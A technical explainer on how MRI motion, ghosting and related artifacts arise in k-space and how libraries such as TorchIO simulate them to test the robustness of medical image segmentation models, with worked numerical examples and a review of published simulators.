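# Simulating MRI motion, bias-field and undersampling artifacts to stress-test models

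## How an MR image is formed and how models are stress-tested

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of soft tissue with a strong magnet and radio waves. Hospitals use it to look for strokes, tumours, multiple sclerosis and the shrinkage that comes with dementia. Machine-learning models now do part of the reading, such as outlining a tumour, measuring a brain structure or flagging a bleed. Real scans have faults, which radiologists call artifacts. Patients move, the image comes out brighter on one side, or the scanner skips some measurements to save time. Developers mostly test their models on scans without these faults. An easy way to find out how these faults affect a model is to add them to a clean scan in software and run the model again.

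The value of that test depends on how closely the added artifact resembles a real one. When a person moves during an MRI scan, the image may show several faint copies of the skull laid across the brain, rather than the smear seen in a long-exposure photograph. This happens because the scanner doesn't measure the image directly.

### k-space

The signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat. A radio pulse tips them out of line with the magnet, and as they rotate they give off a radio signal whose frequency is proportional to the local magnetic field (about 64 MHz in a 1.5 tesla scanner). The scanner then switches on gradients, extra fields that grow stronger along one direction (Ridgway, 2010, *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians*). Nuclei in different places now rotate at different rates and fall out of step in a regular pattern. Each measurement adds up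 the signal from the whole slice under one such pattern, and the total measures how strongly the anatomy matches a wave of a particular spacing and direction, which together define a spatial frequency.

k-space is the grid of all these measurements. Each entry gives the strength and offset of one wave, and the sum of all the waves is the image. In symbols, the two are a Fourier pair:

$$S(\mathbf{k})=\int \rho(\mathbf{r})\,e^{-i2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\,d\mathbf{r},\qquad \rho(\mathbf{r})=\int S(\mathbf{k})\,e^{+i2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\,d\mathbf{k}$$

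Here $\mathbf{r}$ is a position in the body in millimetres, $\rho(\mathbf{r})$ is the image (the signal at that position), $\mathbf{k}$ is a spatial frequency in cycles per millimetre with one component for each direction, $S(\mathbf{k})$ is the k-space value at that frequency, and $i$ is the square root of −1. The dot product $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is the number of cycles of the wave between the origin and $\mathbf{r}$. The scanner carries out the left-hand equation physically, and the computer carries out the right-hand one, the inverse Fourier transform, using sums instead of integrals because the grid is finite.

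Zaitsev, Maclaren and Herbst (2015), in *Motion Artefacts in MRI*, point out that changing a single k-space sample alters, in theory, the entire image. No sample corresponds to a single place in the body, so k-space faults look very different from a scratch or a smudge.

Entries near the centre of k-space represent broad waves, which carry the contrast and coarse shapes, while those near the edge represent fine waves, which carry borders and small detail. In *k-Space tutorial*, Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008) show this on a heart scan with a teaching program they built. Keeping only the centre preserves light and dark regions but loses the contours, while keeping only the edge leaves an outline. When they kept the central 30% of the lines, much of the fine detail vanished and false ripples appeared beside sharp boundaries, but they note that keeping 80% usually makes little visible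 difference.

### Why a scan takes minutes

A scanner fills k-space one line at a time in the standard scheme. It reads out a whole line while one gradient stays on, with only microseconds between neighbouring samples. To reach the next line it has to start again with a new radio pulse, and just before the readout it applies a brief gradient in the other direction, at a slightly different strength each time. This second step is phase encoding, and the direction in which the lines stack up is the phase-encoding direction. The wait from one pulse to the next is the repetition time, TR. Ridgway gives the resulting scan time as

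$$\text{scan time}=\text{TR}\times N_P$$

where $N_P$ is the number of phase-encoding steps. With 256 lines and a TR of half a second, a slice takes 128 seconds. Three-dimensional scans have two phase-encoding directions and often take longer. One example is the brain scan that Marchetto, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Robust retrospective motion correction of head motion*, ran at a resolution of 1 mm, which took 5 minutes 38 seconds.

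Samples within a line of k-space are acquired almost simultaneously, but the first and last lines can be acquired minutes apart. If the patient moves between lines, the lines are inconsistent, and the resulting artifacts spread mostly along the phase-encoding direction. When the inconsistency repeats at regular intervals across k-space, as it can with breathing, it causes ghosting, in which faint, displaced copies of the object appear in the image.

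When the head moves matters as much as how far it moves. Zaitsev and colleagues simulated a sudden 10° turn of a digital test object at different points in the scan. The effect was negligible when only the last eighth of the k-space lines came from the new position. They generally saw hardly any artifact as long as the mismatched data lay more than halfway out from the centre of k-space. Scans that collect the centre first and work outwards tolerate late movement even better. A slow drift did surprisingly little harm when the lines were collected in simple order, less than the same drift would do to a photograph with an equally long exposure. When the lines were collected in two interleaved passes, the same drift produced strong ghosts. So a simulator that specifies how far the head moved, but not when it moved or the order of the lines, omits much of what determines the image.

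### What a movement does to k-space

Head motion is usually modeled as rigid, meaning that the head only translates and rotates. Six numbers describe this motion, three shifts and three angles. Translation and rotation each have a simple counterpart in k-space, and nearly every motion simulator relies on the two rules that follow.

Suppose the head turns by a rotation $R$ about the centre of the image and then shifts by a vector $\mathbf{d}$. Tissue that was at $\mathbf{u}$ is now at $\mathbf{r}=R\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{d}$. Putting that into the first Fourier integral gives the k-space of the moved head, $S'$, in terms of the old one:

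$$S'(\mathbf{k})=e^{-i2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{d}}\;S(R^{-1}\mathbf{k})$$

If the head translates without rotating, only the exponential remains. It multiplies k-space by a phase ramp, which leaves the size of every entry unchanged and shifts its phase (the offset of its wave) in proportion to its distance from the centre. With rotation alone, only the second factor remains, and k-space rotates by the same angle as the head.

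For example, in an image 256 mm wide with 1 mm pixels, the edge of k-space lies at 0.5 cycles per millimetre. If the head shifts by 2 mm along the phase-encoding direction, the resulting phase ramp leaves the central line unchanged. A line halfway to the edge, at 0.25 cycles per millimetre, gains half a cycle, or 180°, which flips its sign.

If the head sat in the new position for every line, the image would simply show it 2 mm further along. Artifacts appear when only some lines carry the ramp, because the inverse Fourier transform combines all the lines as if they came from one motionless object. Rotation also makes the sampling uneven, because lines measured after a turn lie at an angle to the earlier ones. Marchetto and colleagues describe how this leaves some regions of k-space with too many samples and others with too few. Reconstruction cannot fully repair the gaps, even when the movement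 is known exactly.

### Coils and the magnitude image

Each entry in k-space is a complex number. It has a size and a phase, and the image that comes out of the inverse transform is complex too. Modern scanners also listen with many receive coils at once, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. *Cardiac MR*, an introduction to the physics of heart scans, includes this in the signal equation by giving every coil $j$ its own sensitivity map $c_j(\mathbf{r})$:

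$$S_j(\mathbf{k})=\int e^{-i2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\,\big[c_j(\mathbf{r})\,\rho(\mathbf{r})\big]\,d\mathbf{r}$$

The scanner in Marchetto's experiment had a 64-channel array, so each scan produced 64 such tables. The computer turns each coil's table into an image and merges the images, often by taking the square root of the sum of their squared magnitudes at each pixel.

Hospitals usually keep only the magnitude image, which stores the size of each complex voxel (3D pixel) value and drops the phase. For example, $3+4i$ and $-5$ are both stored as 5. The raw multi-coil data are commonly unavailable for population studies or large clinical studies, according to *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*. Most artifact software therefore Fourier-transforms the magnitude image into a pseudo k-space, makes its changes there, and transforms the result back into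 an image.

### How often patients move

Estimates of how many clinical scans show motion vary a lot, depending on who is scanned and who grades the images. In *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 28% for a large sample of brain scans from the 39 public hospitals of greater Paris. According to *Your Donations in Action*, a profile from the Radiological Society of North America, Jalal Andre's team at the University of Washington reviewed a week of clinical examinations and found significant motion in 7.5% of outpatient examinations and 29.4% of inpatient and emergency examinations.

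Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, found motion artifacts in the scans of 57 (7.4%) of 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. They counted motion only where two readers agreed on it, but individual readers saw it in 11% to 25% of scans. A fair range for adults is 7% to 30%, with the upper part more typical of acutely ill people. Rates are higher in small children. In *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children Under Six Years of Age*, 40.1% of head examinations had pronounced motion artifacts, although most took less than two minutes.

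The datasets used to build models contain much less of this. In *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images*, Bottani, Burgos and colleagues (2021) observe that most machine-learning methods are trained and validated on research scans, which follow standardised protocols and pass strict quality control. Loizillon's team wanted clean scans to corrupt, so they selected only the 1143 scans from a large Alzheimer's research archive that had passed two levels of quality control and showed no motion.

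Filtering out blurred scans removes a disproportionate number of old and disabled people. In the Danish data, the odds of a motion artifact rose by about 60% with each decade of age and were more than twice as high in patients with weakness or paralysis of a limb. Filtering also hides a drop in accuracy on scans with motion. The commercial AI tool that Krag and colleagues tested was 88% accurate at detecting haemorrhage in scans without motion and 67% accurate in scans with it, though only 12 of the 775 patients had a haemorrhage.

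### The stress test

A stress test begins with a clean scan that an expert has already labelled. The tester adds one artifact at a set strength, runs the trained model on the result with its weights frozen, and measures how far the output has changed from the clean case. Then the tester does it again at the next severity level, and again for the next artifact. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, write the corrupted image as

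$$I^{(a,\ell)}=T_a(I;\,\theta_{a,\ell},\,\xi_a)$$

where $I$ is the clean image, $T_a$ is the generator for artifact $a$, $\theta_{a,\ell}$ is the strength that belongs to severity level $\ell$, and $\xi_a$ holds whatever the generator draws at random. They ran seven artifacts at five settings each.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, followed this procedure closely on 271 brain-tumour cases that their model had not seen in training. They added noise, blur, a contrast change or a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness that does not come from the tissue), kept the expert outlines fixed and reran the model. For each setting, they drew one random pattern and applied it to every patient, so that only the anatomy differed between cases. They describe the exercise as a controlled proxy for a change of scanner or protocol, not a replacement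 for tests on data from new hospitals. Keeping the outlines fixed is safe for noise, which does not move the tumour, but needs more care for simulated motion, which may shift the head slightly relative to the expert's outline.

Severity levels have no common scale, so level 3 in one paper may be a much milder test than level 3 in another. Mielcarz and colleagues chose their levels by eye and warn against reading them as clinical grades. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), the third of five levels is meant to match moderate degradation in the clinic, and the fifth is meant to match degradation that clinicians rarely see. Loizillon and colleagues measured noise and contrast in real hospital scans and tuned the generators to match.

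For segmentation, where the model marks which voxels belong to a structure, the usual measure is the Dice score. If $A$ and $B$ are two sets of marked voxels, then

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

with 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical sets. Say the expert marks 100 voxels as tumour. On the clean scan the model marks 80, of which 72 are also in the expert's outline, and the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. On the corrupted scan it marks 60, with 48 of them inside the outline, and scores 2 × 48 / (100 + 60) = 0.60. The artifact has cost the model 0.20.

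Missing the same number of voxels lowers the score more for small structures than for large ones. Missing 3 voxels of a 10-voxel lesion lowers it to 0.82, while missing 3 out of 1000 leaves it above 0.99. Averages over many patients can hide low scores on small lesions if most of the tumours are large.

Measuring accuracy with Dice requires an expert outline for every scan. Some studies instead compare the model's output on the corrupted scan with its output on the clean one. Mielcarz and colleagues use this measure, called segmentation consistency, alongside their measurements of the models' internal representations. In the example above, if the two outputs share 49 voxels, the consistency is 2 × 49 / (80 + 60) = 0.70. Consistency measures only stability. A model that misses the same half of a tumour on both scans scores 1, and a model whose output is more accurate on the corrupted scan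 scores below 1.

Two open-source Python libraries, TorchIO and MONAI (the Medical Open Network for AI), supply transforms that generate artifacts, so most researchers do not write their own. TorchIO (Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin, 2021) loads and augments medical images, while MONAI is a broader framework that also includes network architectures and training tools. The developers meant these transforms mainly for training, to show a model more variety than its dataset contains, but they can also be used for testing. Loizillon's team used TorchIO's motion transform, which assembles one scan from several simulated head positions.

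## Simulating head motion in k-space

In *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation* (2019), Shaw, Sudre and colleagues introduced the method behind that transform to train segmentation networks on scans with motion artefacts. They described the full algorithm in *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts* (2020). It assumes that the head holds still in a series of positions, with sudden jumps between them. For each position, the algorithm makes a moved copy of the clean volume and keeps only the part of k-space that the scanner would have collected while the head was there.

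### Shaw's algorithm

The program draws $N$ random movements, each with three rotation angles between −30° and 30°, three shifts between −10 and 10 mm, and a time. The angles and shifts follow Poisson distributions, so small movements are common and large ones rare, while the time is uniform over the scan. Because the scanner fills k-space in a fixed order, each time corresponds to a point in k-space, and the $N$ times divide k-space into $N+1$ segments. The mask $M_i$ is one in the segment acquired with the head in position $i$ and zero elsewhere.

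Left uncorrected, these movements can carry the head far from where it started, so that the expert's labels no longer fit. Shaw and colleagues show a case in which the brain leaves the field of view. They therefore work out an average movement and remove it:

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat w_i\,\log A_i\Big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the matrix of movement $i$, $\hat w_i$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The formula uses a logarithm because rotation matrices don't average well entry by entry. In two dimensions, the plain average of a 90° turn to the left and a 90° turn to the right is a matrix of zeros, which would shrink the head to a point. The matrix logarithm converts a rotation into an angle about an axis, which averages like an ordinary number, and the exponential converts the average back into a matrix. If a turn of 10° has weight 0.75 and a turn of −6° about the same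 axis has weight 0.25, the average is a turn of 6°.

To get the weight of a position, the program takes the k-space of the clean image $I_0$, keeps only that position's segment, transforms it back into an image and adds up the brightness:

$$w_i=\sum_{\text{voxels}}\big|\,\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_i\odot\mathcal F(I_0)\big)\big|,\qquad \hat w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Segments near the centre of k-space carry most of the brightness and determine where the brain appears, so the head's position while the scanner collected the centre should get the most weight. The paper leaves the magnitude bars implicit, but without them the sum would cancel to zero for every segment except the one containing the central entry of k-space, because that entry equals the sum of the whole image.

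Reimplementing the algorithm as printed would remove most of the motion, because it subtracts the average again at every movement while the movements accumulate. For example, two equally weighted shifts of 4 mm and then 2 mm put the head at 0, 4 and 6 mm before any correction, and the printed formula changes these positions to −3, −2 and −3 mm. It seems safer to compute one average position and subtract it from the whole path. *Global displacement induced by rigid motion simulation during MRI acquisition* (Reguig, Lapert and colleagues, 2022) describes Shaw's correction this way.

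The rest is straightforward. For each corrected position the program resamples the clean volume with B-spline interpolation, always starting from the original so that interpolation errors don't pile up. It Fourier-transforms each copy into $K_i$, joins the segments, and inverts the result:

$$K=\sum_{i=0}^{N}M_i\odot K_i,\qquad I_a=\big|\mathcal F^{-1}(K)\big|$$

The masks cover all of k-space without overlapping, so every entry of $K$ comes from exactly one head position. Processing a volume of about 256 voxels per side took roughly 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. The method starts from magnitude images, so it lacks the phase of the original scan and the data from the separate coils.

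Centring the head doesn't always keep the labels valid. Shaw and colleagues consider a head that spent half the scan in one place and half in another, and conclude that only an uncertain segmentation would be correct. A Dice score against the old outline therefore has no clear meaning at the highest severity levels.

### One bright point

To see what joining the segments does, suppose the image is a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, with a bright point of value 1 at pixel 0. Its k-space has eight entries, from $k=-4$ to $k=3$, all equal to 1 because a point contains every frequency equally. The scanner collects them in that order, and just before it collects $k=2$, the point moves to pixel 1.

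By the shift rule, an entry collected after the move gains the factor $e^{-i2\pi k/8}$. For $k=2$ that factor is $-i$, and for $k=3$ it is about $-0.71-0.71i$. The computer knows nothing of the move and inverts as usual:

$$x(n)=\frac18\sum_{k=-4}^{3}S(k)\,e^{+i2\pi kn/8}$$

At pixel 0 every exponential is 1, so the six unmoved entries contribute 6, and the total is $(5.29-1.71i)/8=0.66-0.21i$, with magnitude 0.70. The table gives the magnitudes at all eight pixels, along with two variations on the same one-pixel move.

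| Entries collected after the move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k=2$ and $3$ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| $k=0$ to $3$ | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| odd $k$ only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A move of one pixel puts signal into all eight pixels. The move changes only phases in k-space, so the squared magnitudes still add up to 1 in every row. The artifact therefore puts signal in the wrong place without adding any. When the move comes halfway through the acquisition, at $k=0$, the copy at the new position is stronger.

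In the last row, the scanner collects the even entries first and the odd ones afterwards, with the move in between. Half of the entries come from each position, as in the row above, but the different order replaces the spread with sharp copies at pixels 4 and 5, half the image away.

Shaw's masks are contiguous blocks, which suits a scanner that works steadily from one side of k-space to the other, but many scans collect lines in a different order. In *MoSAIK*, Dabrowski, Kamath and colleagues (2026) simulate motion for turbo spin-echo, a common fast brain scan that typically collects 14 to 18 lines after each pulse, spaced at regular intervals across k-space. They read the line order from the scanner's metadata. When the lines are sorted into k-space order, a simple path of the head through time becomes a rapid oscillation between positions. A block-based simulator would turn the same path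 into a few clean steps, with quite different artifacts.

### Early, late and central movements

The bright point is partly misleading because its k-space entries are all equally large, while in a head the central ones are far larger than the rest. A late move therefore degrades the image of the point more than it would an image of a brain, which fits the negligible effect in Zaitsev's simulation.

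When the scanner fills k-space line by line from one edge to the other, a late movement leaves the coarse shapes and contrast intact because the centre is already recorded. Only the fine waves come from the new position. They no longer line up with the edges they should sharpen, so ripples appear beside the skull and cortex. An early movement has nearly the same effect, because the first lines also lie at the edge of k-space. In a pseudo k-space the two halves mirror each other, so early and late shifts produce the same kind of ringing, but after an early movement the head appears in its new position.

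If the head moves while the scanner is recording near the centre of k-space, both head positions contribute large values that encode the coarse shape, so the image contains two overlapping heads. Shaw and colleagues associate movement during the recording of central k-space with ghosting, movement during the recording of outer k-space with ringing, and many small movements throughout the scan with the slight blur that is most common in practice.

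The effect of a movement also depends on its duration. Reguig and colleagues simulated a head that moves away and comes back, in 456 combinations of size, duration and timing, then used registration software to measure how far the whole head seemed to have shifted. Shaw's weighted average predicts a large shift when the movement falls at the centre of k-space, but they measured little or none when the movement was short (about 4 to 15 seconds in an eight-minute scan).

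The object's shape also mattered. In a one-dimensional test with a 10-pixel movement, an object with soft edges shifted by 8 pixels and one with sharp edges by only 1. The sharp object has more of its signal in the outer frequencies, which the movement didn't affect.

The effect also depended on the direction of the shift. A short shift along the phase-encoding direction at the centre of k-space barely displaced the head in the image, because the phase a shift adds to each line grows with the line's distance from the centre. A 4 mm shift adds only 14° to a line 0.01 cycles per millimetre away. A shift along the readout direction changes the phases within every line, including the central one.

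So the correction meant to keep the head aligned with its labels can itself misalign them. Reguig and colleagues found that this misalignment inflates any voxel-by-voxel measure of severity. For one motion, the average error was 4 after registration, 6 with the weighted average, and 8 with squared weights, which is nearly the same as using the head's position at the centre of k-space. They advise registering the corrupted volume to the clean one after every simulation, which seems well worth the extra computing time for a segmentation stress test. If a structure five voxels wide shifts by one voxel across its width, its Dice score with the unshifted structure is only 0.80, and without registration that drop would be wrongly attributed to the model.

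### TorchIO's RandomMotion

TorchIO adapted Shaw's method in a transform called RandomMotion. The code is short, and at its default settings it works like this:

1. Draw two movements. Each has three angles between −10° and 10° and three shifts between −10 and 10 mm, with all values equally likely.
2. Place the movements one third and two thirds of the way through the scan, then shift each time at random by up to a tenth of the scan in either direction.
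3. Make a moved copy of the clean volume for each movement, rotating about the centre of the volume and using linear interpolation.
4. Fourier-transform the clean volume and the two copies.
5. Cut k-space at the two times along the last axis of the array. Give the segment that contains the centre to the clean volume and the outer segments to the moved copies.
6. Invert the result and keep the real part.

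None of these steps removes the average movement. Instead, step 5 always takes the centre of k-space from the unmoved head, so the labels roughly fit. With two movements, the centre always lies in the middle segment, so every simulated patient starts out of position, moves into place for the middle of the scan and moves out again. The clean segment covers a third of the lines on average and never less than 13%. It shrinks with more movements, to around 3% with 30. Reguig's results suggest that the head may appear displaced when the segment is that short.

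The protected centre also rules out some of the worst artifacts, but its effect depends on the number of movements. With one movement, the cut falls between 35% and 65% of the way through k-space and can pass through the centre. With two, both cuts are at least 6.7% of the k-space lines away from the centre. TorchIO's documentation states that more movements give more distorted images. This is a fair general rule, but going from one movement to two may be an exception. A tester who uses the number of movements to set severity levels should check that the images get worse at each level.

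Linear interpolation also blurs the moved copies. When a copy moves by half a voxel, each new voxel is the average of two neighbours, which reduces a wave at half the maximum frequency to 71% of its amplitude and removes a wave at the maximum frequency. The moved copies supply these outer frequencies, so some of the blur in a TorchIO image comes from the resampling and would not occur in a scanner. B-splines, which Shaw used, weaken these frequencies less, and phase ramps don't weaken them at all.

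Step 6 keeps the real part, whereas Shaw and a scanner would take the magnitude, so brightness can be negative. In the one-point example the real parts are 0.66, 0.34, 0.04, −0.21, 0.09, −0.09, 0.21 and −0.04. A magnitude image has no negative values, so a model may react to something that would never appear in a hospital scan.

The axis chosen in step 5 sets the direction in which the artifact spreads. Wu, Sokolska and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced motion artifact simulator for structural MRI with MP-RAGE sequence*, point out that TorchIO assumes phase encoding from head to foot. They made the direction a setting, and the ghosts appeared along the chosen direction. Of two real scans from an autism research archive, one had artifacts running front to back and the other left to right. Strictly, TorchIO uses whichever axis comes last in the array, so the direction depends on how the file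 stores the volume. For a single slice whose last axis has length one, both cuts fall at zero at the default settings, the last moved copy fills all of k-space, and the output is a displaced slice with no motion artifact.

In the GitHub discussion *Allow controlling intensity of RandomMotion transform*, a user asked for a setting to control severity. Another contributor replied that this is difficult, because the same movement causes very different artifacts depending on when it happens, and suggested measuring the difference between the images before and after the transform. The transform's developer, who called his version of Shaw's method "a bit simplified", proposed blending the corrupted image with the clean one, but the contributor objected that this is unrealistic. The objection is sound, because the Fourier transform of a blend is the blend of the two k-spaces, so each affected line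 would come from a head in two places at once. Blending does allow severity to be adjusted smoothly, but the adjustment doesn't correspond to a change in the amount of movement.

### The rewritten Motion class

Version 2 of the library replaces RandomMotion with TorchIO's *Motion*. It still cites Shaw and defaults to two movements and ranges of 10, but translation is now in voxels instead of millimetres. This makes no difference on a scan with 1 mm voxels, but on one with slices 5 mm apart, a shift of 10 voxels across the slices is 50 mm.

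The new class also splits k-space along a random axis, which adds variety to a training set and removes the fixed head-to-foot assumption. Random axes are less suitable for testing one particular protocol, because about a third of the simulated 3D scans will have the cuts along the readout direction, where samples are taken too quickly for the head to move between them.

The old code drew separate movements for each image of a patient, which makes sense if the T1 and T2 scans were taken one after the other. The new code draws one list of movements and applies it to all the images. The old code also recorded the times of the movements along with the angles and shifts, so a user could rebuild an artifact exactly. The new code records the angles and shifts but not the times or the axis, so replaying the record could well give a different image.

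In version 1 of TorchIO, the Motion class applied movements at times the user specified, but in version 2 the class of that name draws them at random. According to TorchIO's *Migrating from v1 to v2*, a single number now generally means a fixed value and a pair of numbers means a range. However, the page for Motion still defines a single number $d$ as the range from $-d$ to $d$. Passing a pair makes the range explicit.

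The same seed and settings will therefore not reproduce an old stress test in the new version. The description "TorchIO motion, 10 degrees, 10 mm" is incomplete without the version, and keeping the corrupted volumes is safer still. Olsson and colleagues modified the transform before comparing it with real motion.

### Where the movements come from

The alternative to random jumps that needs the least computation is to leave out rotation and apply only phase shifts. It takes one Fourier transform and one inverse, however many times the head moves. In *FRNET*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a network that separates infants' brains from their skulls. They gave every k-space line its own random shift from a Gaussian distribution, at two strengths. But a head cannot jump to an unrelated position at every line, and Reguig and colleagues consider translation alone a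 poor fit for the brain, where rotation also matters.

Other simulators model motion as separate events. *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for MRI Brain Motion Correction* (Safari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces 5, 10 or 15 slabs of k-space, each 3 to 7 lines thick, with lines from a head that has turned by up to 7° and shifted by up to 5 mm. The lines between the slabs are unchanged, as if the patient repeatedly moved and returned to exactly the same position. The three levels differ only in the number of slabs. With 15 slabs, about 75 lines are affected on average if none overlap.

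Real people move in more specific ways. Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, asked eight volunteers to nod, shake their heads, turn slightly to one side or lower their chins during a scan. They wrote a simulator that reproduces these movements. A mild case has one movement of up to 5°, and a severe case has three of up to 15°. In both cases they also add smaller random changes in the remaining angle and the three shifts, partly because a real head doesn't turn about the centre of the image.

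This off-centre pivot matters more than it may seem. If the head turns by $R$ about a point $\mathbf{c}$, tissue at $\mathbf{u}$ ends up at

$$R(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{c})+\mathbf{c}=R\mathbf{u}+(I-R)\,\mathbf{c}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a rotation about the image centre plus a shift of $(I-R)\mathbf{c}$. With a pivot in the neck, 80 mm below the centre, a nod of 5° carries the middle of the image about 7 mm. TorchIO draws its angles and shifts independently, so a nod and the shift that belongs with it come together only by chance.

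Simulated motion can also come from recordings of real people. Functional MRI images the whole brain every few seconds, so the series shows how the head moved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Motion correction for brain MRI using deep learning*, built 42 paths from such recordings to train their correction network, MC-Net. The recorded movements were under 2 mm and 2°, so the researchers multiplied them by eight. They kept only the motion within the image plane and set the position at the middle of each path to zero. To apply a path, they used a non-uniform Fourier transform, which handles rotation without resampling the image because it evaluates k-space at points off the regular grid. They then added phase ramps for the shifts. This method needs no moved copies of the image, so the head can take a new position at every line of k-space, whereas Reguig and colleagues found no study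 based on moved copies that used more than 32 positions.

By default, TorchIO draws three shifts uniformly between −10 and 10 mm, which combine to a typical displacement of 10 mm. That is five times the largest movement in MC-Net's recordings, but those were of research volunteers, and a confused or frightened patient may move much more. Multiplying the recorded movements by eight makes them larger but keeps the timing of someone trying to lie still.

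*Motion-Robust T2\* Quantification from Gradient Echo MRI with Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (2025) starts with 82 head-motion curves, also from functional MRI. Its simulator generates 90 new curves for training by finding the main patterns of variation in 40 of the originals and combining them in random proportions. It applies motion only to k-space lines for which the head is more than 2 mm from its median position, so smaller displacements do not affect the simulated image.

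The recording can also come from deliberate motion. *Vendor-Agnostic Joint Relaxometry and Myelin Water Fraction Mapping* (2026) estimated the path of a volunteer who moved continuously during one scan, then scaled that path by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and applied it to a motion-free scan. This makes a good severity scale because only the amplitude changes, not the timing, but it covers only one pattern of movement.

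Synthetic paths can imitate some features of real head motion. Reguig and colleagues add together slow drift, sudden steps and the brief nod of a swallow. The simulations in *Rigid Motion Estimation using Accelerated Iterative Coordinate Descent (REACT) for MR Imaging* (2026) include a random walk, in which each position starts from the last, scaled to 9 mm of movement per minute. For a stress test, recorded paths seem the better default where available, with synthetic ones to cover the large movements that volunteers rarely make. However realistic the path is, the simulation needs the scan's line order to get the timing right.

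### Where a rigid model fails

All of these simulators treat the head as a rigid object, which is a good approximation for the skull and brain. Wang and colleagues note that simulated rigid motion leaves out how the brain pulses with each heartbeat. It also leaves out how a moving head disturbs the magnetic field, and the altered signal from tissue that has moved between radio pulses. The jaw, tongue and neck, which are often in the image, also don't move rigidly with the skull.

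In the chest and abdomen the approximation breaks down. When a person breathes in, the front of the belly rises while the spine hardly moves, and no single rotation and shift describes both. If $\mathbf{d}(\mathbf{u})$ is the displacement of the tissue at $\mathbf{u}$, k-space becomes

$$S'(\mathbf{k})=\int\rho(\mathbf{u})\,e^{-i2\pi\mathbf{k}\cdot(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{d}(\mathbf{u}))}\,d\mathbf{u}$$

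Because the points move by different amounts, the factor containing $\mathbf{d}$ can't be taken out of the integral as a phase ramp, as it could if they all moved equally. So no simple edit of the k-space lines reproduces the motion.

Simulators often make the edit anyway. Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*, give the usual formula for breathing and heartbeat, a phase error that swings back and forth from line to line:

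$$\phi(k_y)=\Delta\,k_y\sin(\alpha k_y+\beta)$$

$k_y$ is the position of the line along the phase-encoding direction, $\Delta$ sets the size of the movement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its frequency and starting point. Lines within a chosen distance of the centre of k-space get no phase error. The formula produces ghosts, but it slides the entire slice back and forth, so the spine's ghosts are as strong, relative to its brightness, as those of the belly wall. In a test of a model that outlines the liver, the ghosts could therefore appear in the wrong places.

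A more faithful simulator would keep Shaw's masks but replace his rotation matrices with a deformation field, which gives every voxel its own displacement. This requires a source of deformation fields, which are especially hard to produce for the heart because its walls thicken and blood flows in and out of the slice as it beats. For scans that record a series of frames, the same review describes a simpler method, which combines k-space lines from frames recorded at different moments into one image. The simulator then doesn't need a deformation model, because the tissue actually deformed between one group of lines and the next.

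## Simulating ghosting and spikes

A program can produce ghosts without simulating movement by weakening k-space lines at regular intervals. It can also imitate a spike, a brief electrical fault, by changing a single k-space sample, which covers the whole image in stripes. Both take only a few lines of code, and TorchIO includes them.

### Where ghosts come from

Ghosts come from anything that changes rhythmically during the scan. In the brain, the source is mostly blood and cerebrospinal fluid (CSF, the clear liquid around the brain), which pulse with the heartbeat. In the chest and abdomen, the sources are breathing and the beating heart.

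Suppose an artery brightens and darkens with each heartbeat while everything around it stays the same, and the scanner collects $P$ lines of k-space per heartbeat. Line $k$ of the artery's signal is then multiplied by $1+b\cos(2\pi k/P)$, where $b$ is the size of the fluctuation. A cosine is half the sum of two opposite phase ramps, and each ramp shifts the image. If $v(n)$ is the clean image of the artery along the phase-encoding direction and $N$ is the number of lines, the scanner produces

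$$\tilde v(n)=v(n)+\frac b2\,v\!\left(n+\frac NP\right)+\frac b2\,v\!\left(n-\frac NP\right)$$

The artery appears in its true position and again $N/P$ pixels to either side. Any part of a copy that extends past one edge of the image wraps around to the opposite edge.

$P$ is the pulsation period $T$ divided by the repetition time (TR), so the distance to the ghost is $N\times\text{TR}/T$ pixels. *Differentiating CSF flow artifacts from pathology* (Pai, Boutet and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for CSF, with an extra factor for the number of times the scanner repeats each line to average out noise. With 256 lines and a TR of 0.5 seconds, a breath every 4 seconds puts the ghosts 32 pixels away. A heartbeat every 0.8 seconds puts them 160 pixels away, so they wrap around and appear 96 pixels away in the other direction.

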